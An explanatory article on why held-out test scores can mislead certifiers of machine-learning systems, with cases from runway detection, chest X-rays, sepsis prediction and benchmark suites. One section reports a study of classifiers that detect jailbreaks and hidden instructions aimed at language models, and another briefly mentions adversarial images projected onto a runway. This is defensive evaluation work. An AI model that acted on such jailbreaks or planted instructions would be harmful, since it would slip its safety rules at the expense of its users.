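# Evaluating the out-of-distribution performance of AI systems for certification

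## What do in-distribution, out-of-distribution and certification mean?

Out-of-distribution performance is how well a machine-learned system works on data that differ from its training data. It matters wherever an authority must approve such a system before people rely on it, for instance in aviation, road transport or medicine. Developers usually test a system on examples they collected along with its training data. In service, the system has to handle different airports, hospitals and weather, and it may fail several times as often as it did in testing. Certification is an authorised body's formal decision that a system meets set requirements. Because that decision concerns the system in service, the body needs to know what kind of data each test score is based on.

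One example is the runway detector that Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* to study ways of catching its errors in flight. During landing, a forward-facing camera takes images and the detector draws a box around the runway in each one. Other software then calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image.

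### Training, testing and the IID assumption

The detector is a function f that turns an image X into an answer f(X), and its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the loss ℓ(f(X), Y), which measures how far the detector's answer is from the correct answer Y, is small on average over examples with known answers. Dario and colleagues trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and kept 1,458 images of five other runways to check their choices along the way. They then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways. The detector failed on about 20% of the test images, meaning that it missed the runway or drew a false box.

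Scores of this kind usually rest on the assumption that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (IID): every example comes from the same probability distribution, and no draw influences another. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write P_tr(X, Y) for the distribution of the training data and P_te(X, Y) for that of the data on which the model must perform. Each distribution gives the model an expected loss:

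R_tr(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P_tr

R_te(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P_te

A held-out test set is data that the developer collected in the same way as the training data but did not train on. The average loss on this set estimates R_tr, and the estimate becomes more precise as the set grows. If P_te equals P_tr, data from P_te are in-distribution (ID), and the same average also estimates R_te. If P_te differs from P_tr, data from P_te are out-of-distribution (OOD), and a larger held-out set does not correct for the difference because it only makes the estimate of R_tr more precise.

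The existence of a shift does not determine how large the gap between R_te and R_tr will be, and a model may handle the new data well. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. But slightly blurring every image brings that distance close to its maximum of 1, because blurred and sharp images almost never match pixel for pixel. The bound therefore rules out very little in practice, so evaluators have to measure the gap.

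Both halves of the IID assumption can fail without the developer noticing. Pictures of one runway are so similar that a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets, which is why Dario and colleagues split their data by runway. Whether new data are "identically distributed" depends on how P_tr is defined. If P_tr covers satellite-based pictures of marked runways in general, a new airport is another draw from it, but if it covers only those 22 runways, every new airport is OOD. Mathematics cannot settle which definition applies, because developers never see P_tr itself. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes the population, which exists in the world, from the sample, which is all that a developer has. A held-out score can be interpreted only once the developer has said which population the sample represents.

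Strictly, "out of distribution" (OOD) describes a set of data, since a single image could often have come from either of two overlapping distributions. But engineers also use the term for single inputs that would be very rare in training. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguishes OOD detection, which means flagging such inputs, from OOD generalisation, which means producing correct outputs for them.

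### Kinds of shift

Any joint distribution splits into factors, P(X, Y) = P(X)·P(Y|X) = P(Y)·P(X|Y), and the usual names for shifts record which factor moves.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the correct answer for a given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, dusk changes the pixels in a runway image but not what counts as a runway. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) attribute covariate shift to degraded sensors, weather worse than the designers expected and unbalanced sampling. It also occurs when people use a system in a different place, such as when they drive a car designed for American roads in Britain.

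In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the correct answer for the same image changes. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *LARD 2.0*, a data set for runway detection, although they do not use the term. They trained a detector to find only runways for which the aircraft was inside the permitted approach cone, then scored its output on the same test images under two labelling rules. The strict rule, which matched the detector's training, counted 53,610 runways. The loose rule also included runways just beyond the cone's limits and counted 61,788. The detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well its boxes match the true ones, was 0.697 under the strict rule and 0.650 under the loose one. A detector trained under the loose rule scored higher under that rule (0.694) than under the strict one (0.627).

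Label shift is a change in how common each label is, P(Y), while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, when a program for reading X-rays moves from a specialist clinic to mass screening, the disease becomes rarer but its appearance doesn't change.

Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of groups that were all in the training data. Suppose a detector fails on 5% of daylight images and 40% of dusk images. If 5% of the test images are from dusk, its overall failure rate is 6.75%. An operator who flies half of all approaches at dusk will see a failure rate of 22.5%, even though the training data included dusk images. Yu and colleagues note that evaluations for subpopulation shift therefore focus on the worst group, while evaluations for wholly new domains (new hospitals, cameras or countries) mostly report an average.

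Reweighting the old data cannot produce new classes. Most classifiers rely on what Valdenegro-Toro calls the closed-set assumption, that every input belongs to one of the classes in the training data. A model trained only on cats and dogs therefore has no correct answer for a fox.

Researchers agree more on the formulas for the kinds of shift than on their names. Hodge and colleagues use the arrival of a new class as an example of label shift, but Valdenegro-Toro classes it as feature shift, his other name for covariate shift. His example of label shift is a cough, which meant little before the COVID-19 pandemic but a possible infection during it. Under the definitions of Hodge and colleagues, this is closer to concept shift, because the symptom is the same but the likely diagnosis has changed. A claim about "label shift" therefore needs to state its formula. Moving a system to a new setting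 also combines several kinds of shift. A new airport has unfamiliar pavement and surroundings, and often more runways per picture. Bougacha and colleagues put the share of commercial traffic at airports with two or more runways at 80%, but the first version of their data set covered only airports with one.

### Outside the distribution, outside the design domain, under attack

People often call two other conditions OOD: use of a system in circumstances it was not designed for, and deliberate tampering.

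The operational design domain (ODD) is the written set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the idea to individual machine-learning components in its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. Dario and colleagues wrote an ODD for their runway detector with four conditions: the runway has distinctive markings; the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out and within set angles; the whole runway is visible; and it is clear daylight, without fog or rain.

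An ODD describes operating conditions, while a training distribution describes data, so an input can be inside the ODD but outside the training distribution, or the reverse. A photograph from a real landing in clear weather can satisfy all four clauses of the ODD and still be OOD for this detector, which was trained only on synthetic images. Dario and colleagues left the real footage out of their test for that reason. Images affected by sensor noise or a defocused lens are also OOD, although no clause mentions the state of the camera. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign that is legal, and so inside the ODD, but too rare in the training images for the model to learn. A Chinese sign, by contrast, is outside the ODD of a car built for the European market.

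The runway data included the reverse case. Of the 12,212 training images in the original set, only 7,868 had the aircraft inside the approach cone. Dario and colleagues removed the other 4,344, which would have been in-distribution for a detector trained on the full set but outside its ODD.

Some authors equate OOD with being outside the ODD. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, define OOD samples as those that are explicitly not part of the ODD. EASA uses separate terms: an "outlier" lies outside the range of at least one ODD parameter, while a "novelty" lies inside the ODD as written but would have fallen outside it if the ODD had included one more parameter. A dirty lens could well be a novelty. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), which deals with aviation, likewise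 treats "in-ODD" and "in-distribution" as two requirements, and says the surrounding system should ensure that inputs meet both. The distinction is worth keeping because the remedies differ. If the ODD excludes fog, an operator can avoid flying in it, but only the developer can fill a gap in the training data.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model fail. In EASA's example, an attacker projects images onto a runway, and the landing assistant warns the pilot of an object there. Dario and colleagues list such attacks as a source of in-distribution errors because the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. This is debatable, since the attacker's images do not come from P_tr either. It is more useful to distinguish attacks by how the inputs are chosen. An attacker chooses them by probing the model, so P_te depends on f and changes when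 the developer replaces the detector. Fog does not depend on the detector, so an error rate measured in fog is poor evidence about attacks.

### Assurance, the safety case and who decides

Assurance means using evidence and argument to justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It usually takes the form of a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence combined with a structured argument. The developer derives safety requirements for the whole system, works out what each component must do to meet them, and gathers evidence that each component does so. The case needs approval before deployment, and the developer must maintain it for as long as the system operates.

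The approving body varies by field. In European civil aviation, the developer applies to the competent authority, which decides whether to grant approval. For many products, that authority is EASA. EASA has also released for comment proposed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act.

The claims in a safety case hold only within the operational design domain (ODD). Data inside the ODD but outside the training distribution is a problem for a certifier, because the safety claim covers it but the held-out score does not. EASA's terminology can hide this problem. EASA defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training set, and puts out-of-distribution cases under robustness in adverse conditions. An applicant who shows that a model "generalises" in this sense has not yet shown how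 it performs on other distributions.

### Why a claim must name its shift

Dario and colleagues also ran their detector on copies of the test images that were artificially degraded at three levels of severity. The detector had failed 20.2% of the time on the clean images.

| Degradation | Images with a failure, mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24.2% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| Frosted blur | 27.2% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
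| Brightness | 28.1% | 45.1% | 60.5% |
| Defocus blur | 24.6% | 42.1% | 61.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

Fog did the least harm at every level and noise did the most, although the written ODD forbids fog and does not mention noise. The levels are not in physical units, so "severe" fog and "severe" noise are not strictly comparable, and the fog was computer-generated. Even so, the same detector has fifteen different OOD failure rates here, and their average would not be the failure rate for any actual flight.

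The image source matters in the same way. Bougacha and colleagues trained each detector on images from a single source and tested it at airports absent from the training data. The detector trained on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. Those trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps, both flat satellite imagery, did reasonably well on each other's images.

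More training data would narrow some of these gaps but could not close them all. Yu and colleagues point out that a model cannot generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to its training distribution, and that even reasonable shifts are hard to handle all at once. Concept shift can make some errors unavoidable. If an image contains a runway to report under one labelling rule but not under another, a fixed detector that sees only the image must be wrong under one of them. "Robust to distribution shift" is therefore too broad a claim to check, and a checkable claim has to specify the shift and its measured effect, as in "under mild Gaussian noise the failure rate rises from 20% to 32%".

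### Three ways to evaluate

Yu and colleagues sort the methods for evaluating OOD performance by what test data the evaluator has. An evaluator with labelled data from the new conditions can do performance testing, which here means running the detector on pictures from the new airport and counting its errors. It is difficult to choose data that represent the shift of interest and to keep them from leaking into development.

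Often the available pictures are unlabelled. Performance prediction then estimates the error rate from the model's confidence in its answers, the distance between the new inputs and the training inputs, or how often separately trained models agree. Such an estimate relies on a further assumption, such as that confidence falls when accuracy does, and the distribution shift may make that assumption false.

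When there are no data from the new conditions, evaluators can only study properties of the model or its training data that ought to favour generalisation. Yu and colleagues list distributional robustness (how high the loss can climb under the worst distribution within a set distance of P_tr), stability, invariance across the training domains, and flatness, which means that small changes to the parameters barely alter the loss. They consider this the hardest of the three approaches, though it may reveal more about why models generalise. It may be the only one available for a detector bound for an airport that has not yet opened.

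## Why can a high score on held-out data mislead a certifier?

The margin of error on a held-out score covers only random variation in sampling from the training distribution, P_tr. If the 2,212 test images were independent draws, the 95% margin on the runway detector's 20.2% failure rate would be about 1.7 percentage points either way. The true margin is wider because the images show only 79 runways, but even the wider margin does not account for a shift such as the image noise that tripled the failure rate.

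D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a held-out score as evidence about average performance on future data from the training distribution. It can mislead a certifier who relies on it for more than that, for three reasons. The test set may contain the same accidental patterns as the training set. Several models may get the same score but behave differently on data from other distributions. And people may use the system under conditions that differ from those in which the developer collected the data.

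### Accidents that the training and test data share

Suppose a developer has two models for diagnosing a disease from scans, both trained on data from one hospital. Model A relies on a mark that the hospital's equipment leaves on the image. The mark agrees with the correct diagnosis 95% of the time at this hospital but only 50% of the time at a second one. Model B relies on a real sign of the disease, which is right 90% of the time at both hospitals.

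| | Accuracy on held-out scans, first hospital | Accuracy at second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (shortcut) | 95% | 50% |
| Model B (real sign) | 90% | 90% |

On 2,000 held-out scans from the first hospital, model A gets about 1,900 right and model B about 1,800. If the two models err independently, that difference is six times its standard error, so the developer picks A. More scans from the same hospital would only strengthen the case for A. But at the second hospital, A is wrong ten times as often as in testing.

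Training one model on both signals does not solve the problem. At the first hospital, the mark and the real sign disagree on 14% of scans, and the mark is right in 68% of those cases. If sick and healthy patients are equally common, the most accurate rule at that hospital is to follow the mark every time. At the second hospital, the real sign is right in 90% of the disagreements, so the same rule gets those scans wrong.

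The test set did contain evidence against A. On the 100 or so held-out scans where the mark and the diagnosis conflict, A is always wrong and B is right about 90 times. But to find those scans, the developer has to know about the mark and label each scan for it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared methods for correcting shortcuts when data are scarce and heavily biased. Many of the methods needed such group labels, which people often cannot produce by hand, and an automated tool for finding the groups performed poorly when they were very unequal in size. The validation sets also held so few examples from the small groups that choosing between models became unreliable.

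Adding outside data to the test set helps only if there is enough of it. If a share q of the test scans came from the second hospital, A would score 0.95 − 0.45q, and B would score higher only if q exceeded one-ninth.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on IID test data but fail on OOD data. Its example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on pictures with the original layout, since the moons were smaller. An IID test cannot show whether a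 network uses shape, location or pixel count, because all three rules give the right answers on its pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger data sets do not remove the problem, because many shortcuts come from regularities in the world. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier can use grass to recognise them and then fail on a cow at the beach. The data alone don't determine which rule the developer intended, so somebody has to decide that the classifier should use shape and then build a test in which location and size vary.

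The best-documented medical case is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. They trained image-recognition networks on NIH data, Mount Sinai data or both, and kept all the Indiana images for external testing. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai data into training, tuning and test sets, with each patient's images in only one set. They scored the networks by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

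The model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did worse on each training source alone, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The scores differed because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images counted as pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the positive images but only 20% of the negative ones. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would order 73% of positive–negative pairs correctly and tie on another 25%. Counting each tie as half correct gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

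Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image was an especially strong clue, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the inflated score, Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Overall prevalence was 5% in every cohort, and only the split of positive cases between the sources varied.

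| Pneumonia prevalence, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced cohort produced the lowest held-out score and the highest score in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in score between hospitals alone, because the experimenters changed the suspected cause and the gap between the scores changed too.

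The wider results are more mixed, with internal scores significantly better than external ones in three of five comparisons. Models trained at a single source did about as well in Indiana as at that source, although Indiana had only 39 positive images, too few to rule out a moderate decline. The hospitals' images were also labelled differently, and at Mount Sinai a radiologist's mention of possible pneumonia counted as a positive.

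The risk also exists within a single hospital system. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their portable X-rays apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the scanner type as a shortcut for predicting it. Testing at many hospitals would not expose some shortcuts. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung, score well everywhere and miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

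The same problem affects text. Fomin (2026, *When Benchmarks Lie*) studied classifiers that flag malicious prompts to language models. These prompts include direct requests for harmful content, "jailbreaks" that try to make a model ignore its safety rules, and instructions hidden in documents the model processes. Fomin combined 18 public data sets, with about 105,000 prompts in total, and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations as it processed each prompt. Six of the data sets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier could often label a prompt correctly by recognising its source.

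Three ways of testing the same classifier, built on the model Llama-3.1-8B, gave these results:

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation (each fifth of the data takes a turn as the test set) | 0.996 |
| Official held-out test sets | 0.997 |
| Leaving out one whole data set at a time | 0.912 |

In other words, the share of malicious–benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the gap in AUC between cross-validation and leaving out whole data sets ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. The results for single data sets varied more. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one data set but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another, although the two accuracies in each pair come from different samples. When one data set of hidden instructions was left out, the classifier built on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks and the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

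Part of the fall in AUC may come from how Fomin calculated it. Leaving out each data set in turn produces 17 classifiers (after two sets were merged), and the pooled AUC compares their scores as if they were on one scale. This pooling does not affect the accuracy losses on single data sets or a weighted gap of 12.5 points on data sets with both kinds of prompt.

Fomin then tried seven remedies, including adversarial training to hide the source of a prompt from the classifier, several ways of reweighting or balancing the examples, and removing the features or directions that identified the data set. The best remedy raised overall accuracy on left-out data sets by 0.7 points. The worst, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the data set, lowered it by 1.75 points. It improved detection by 21.4 points on one set of attacks but reduced it by 34.4 points on another,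 probably because some of those directions also carried information about whether a prompt was malicious. Disabling 14 apparent shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that those shortcuts cause the gap. A test that leaves out whole data sets can reveal this weakness without showing how to repair it.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

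If the mark on the scans had matched the diagnosis 90% of the time instead of 95%, models A and B would have tied, and something other than the score would have decided which one the hospital received. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with near-equal held-out scores. The choice among these models does no harm on familiar data but can matter a great deal on unfamiliar data.

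Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, infections grow at first at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate per day and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this growth rate, not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. The two versions fit the early data equally well, however much of it is collected, but the first implies a peak with 30% of the population infected at once and the second a peak below 5%.

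Neural networks have so many parameters that nobody can list all the solutions that fit the training data. D'Amour and colleagues sampled some by training the same model on the same data several times, changing only the random seed, which controls arbitrary choices such as the starting parameters. They checked that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, then ran them on "stress tests", which probe behaviour that the held-out set does not cover.

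For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network. The BiT copies all started from the same initial training and differed only in the final stage of training. The stress tests used ImageNet pictures with severe artificial damage and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

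| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT, mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

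The ResNet copies' performance varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Among these copies, the held-out score was a poor predictor of performance on damaged images, although models of different designs that do better on familiar data often do better on unfamiliar data too. Copies that did well on one kind of damage were not reliably better on another.

In the table, pixelation lowered ResNet-50's score by an average of 56 points, while changing the seed typically moved it by two or three. Most of the loss was common to every copy, so a stress test of any one of them would have revealed it. Underspecification accounts for the smaller differences between copies, which a certifier cannot predict by testing only one.

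D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on images from a camera type not used in training than on the standard test set. A statistical test suggested that the smaller number of images from the new camera type (287, against 3,712 in the standard set) did not explain the difference. Two copies whose stated probabilities were equally reliable on the familiar cameras differed clearly on the new one. A similar experiment with skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between copies for several skin types, but the variation looked larger than chance for only one of them, and the team called that analysis exploratory.

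Language models showed the largest differences. The team trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 versions agreed well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But they differed widely in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A version could be accurate without strong stereotypes, but the standard test could not have shown which versions lacked them.

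Simple models have the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants almost always occur together in groups, and each model used a different set of variants to represent these groups. The models did about equally well on British participants, but their ranking on those participants barely predicted their ranking on participants of other backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.135).

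D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to its design or training method. If a developer retrains an approved system, a certifier therefore cannot assume that the earlier OOD results apply to the new version, even when the code, data and held-out score are unchanged.

### Use that differs from collection

A sepsis model used in hospitals shows what can happen when training labels do not match the job. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking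 Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on more than 38,000 hospitalisations there. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and that only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the study.

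Epic and the Michigan team had measured different things. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and discarded the model's scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not clinically meaningful. A model can score well by predicting what doctors have already noticed and still be of little use as a warning. Much of the discrepancy may therefore be concept shift, since the correct answer for the same patient record depended on the definition. The hospital and the years also differed, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

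*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that further tests of the original model gave AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A certifier who relied on a single external validation would have overestimated or underestimated the model's performance.

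Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports how it performed after it went into service at four health systems, over 227,091 patient encounters. The AUC was 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at the four systems, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. This time the developer's figures were a fair guide to the general level of performance, but not to performance at any particular hospital.

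Even so, the AUC does not show differences that matter for approval. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a single approved threshold would have worked very differently at the two. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters were true cases. The analysis also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis encounters at each system, because the patients met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, and Epic advises against relying on the score at that stage. All four systems had first adjusted the model to their own data, so the study provides no evidence about the unadjusted version. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

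Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the label in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran the second version of the model silently at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, so its scores could not influence treatment. The same scores for the same 198,494 encounters had an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis the researchers applied. If a developer reports an AUC without the definition, a certifier cannot tell which of these figures it is.

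### The case for held-out testing

Held-out testing is still useful, and it is easy to do because the developer only needs to set aside part of an existing data set. External validation requires data from another hospital or airport, with its own permissions, equipment and labelling. Fomin's method avoids collecting new data but needs several data sets and a new round of training for each. This training took minutes for simple classifiers but could be impractical for large models.

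Held-out testing also catches overfitting, where a model fits the peculiarities of individual training examples and fails on new ones from the same source. Zech and colleagues guarded against this by stopping training once results on a separate tuning set no longer improved. They note that without this step, a network would eventually fail at the hospital that supplied its training data as well as elsewhere. Held-out testing catches overfitting only if the test data stayed out of training, which is hard to ensure for models trained on much of the internet.

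A held-out score estimates the right quantity when a system is used under the same conditions in which its data were collected. Mass General Brigham came close to this. It trained its version on its own patients from early 2023 and tested it on its own patients from March to August 2024, and Dutta and colleagues detected no decline over those months. A developer has a good argument for relying on such a score if they can show that the population, equipment and definition of the correct answer will stay the same, and if the test set is large enough to measure the failure rate in question.

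The average can still hide weaker performance on the patients who matter most. About two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and sepsis was rare among them. Under the sepsis definition used in training, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

Certifiers can more safely use a held-out score as a minimum requirement than as a way to rank models. A model that fails on familiar data is unlikely to work on unfamiliar data, so a low score is a good reason to stop evaluating it. But the minimum should not be too high. If the hospital in the worked example had required 93%, it would have approved model A and rejected model B.

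## How are out-of-distribution test sets built?

Fifty labelled scans from the second hospital would have been enough to tell model A from model B, because A would have got about 25 of them right and B about 45. The difficulty is getting such scans, or a fair substitute, before the model goes into use. Evaluators can set aside part of the data they already have, collect new data, alter existing data or generate synthetic data. Each method represents only some distribution shifts.

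### Holding out whole sites, periods and groups

An evaluator who knows where each example came from can hold out whole domains for testing instead of picking test examples at random. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collects ten data sets split by domain, including wildlife photographs grouped by camera and program code grouped by repository.

One of them, Camelyon17, tests whether a model can find tumours in tissue from an unfamiliar hospital. It uses 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, on which pathologists had outlined the tumours. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into 455,954 small square patches and labelled a patch positive if its central area held at least one pixel of tumour. Three hospitals supplied the training patches, a fourth supplied 34,904 patches for choosing settings, and the fifth supplied 85,054 for the final test. The team also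 kept back 33,560 patches from the three training hospitals as an in-distribution check.

Over ten training runs, average accuracy was 93.2% on patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive, so the 23-point gap between the first and last figures is not the typical drop in accuracy at a new hospital. Their in-distribution patches also came from the same slides as the training patches, so 93.2% is probably higher than the model would score on a new slide from one of the training hospitals.

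The fifth hospital's tissue might also be harder to classify, whatever data the model is trained on. To check, the team moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so about 12 points of the loss came from the model's unfamiliarity with the hospital's slides. Training on one slide was probably not enough to remove all of the loss from unfamiliarity.

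The same method works for time. In a data set of 523,846 satellite images, used to train models to name the type of building or land use, the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards. Accuracy in the worst region of the world was 32.3%, compared with 48.6% for a model whose training included some images from the test period. Accuracy differed clearly between regions only when the test images were from later years, so separate tests for place and time would have missed these differences.

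For groups that are already in the training data, the evaluator looks at the worst group's score. On a dataset of 448,000 online comments, a model that flags toxic comments was right 92.2% of the time on average, but 56.0% of the time on the worst combination of label and demographic group mentioned.

Splitting existing data requires little beyond giving up some training examples. Labels stay comparable if the same people applied the same rules to every domain, but this was not the case for the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues collected. The method cannot test a domain for which nobody has collected data. For example, data from five Dutch hospitals provide little evidence about how a system would perform at a clinic in another country with different scanners.

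The WILDS gaps are also a poor guide to how much shifts usually reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues left out data sets without a large drop. In one excluded data set, models listed the kinds of object in a driving scene, and their accuracy did not fall much when the weather, time or place changed.

### Rotating the held-out domain

A single test hospital provides only one observation of how a system performs at a new hospital. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a software testbed that rotates the test domain. With four domains, the evaluator trains on three and tests on the fourth, repeats this until each domain has been the test domain once, and averages the four results.

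Each round also requires choosing settings, such as how fast the parameters change during training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations for each method and test domain, and compared three rules for choosing among them. They repeated the whole study three times on seven image data sets, which meant training 45,900 networks. The table shows the effect on ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, and on invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is meant to stop models from relying on features whose link to the answer varies between domains. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits tinted so that colour predicts the label to a different degree in each domain.

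| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training, average of seven data sets | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 70.2% |

Choosing a model's settings by its results on the test domain leaks information from the test into the model. The leak raised scores by about two points on average for ordinary training, with nearly all of the gain coming from two of the seven data sets. It raised IRM's score on Colored MNIST by 18 points.

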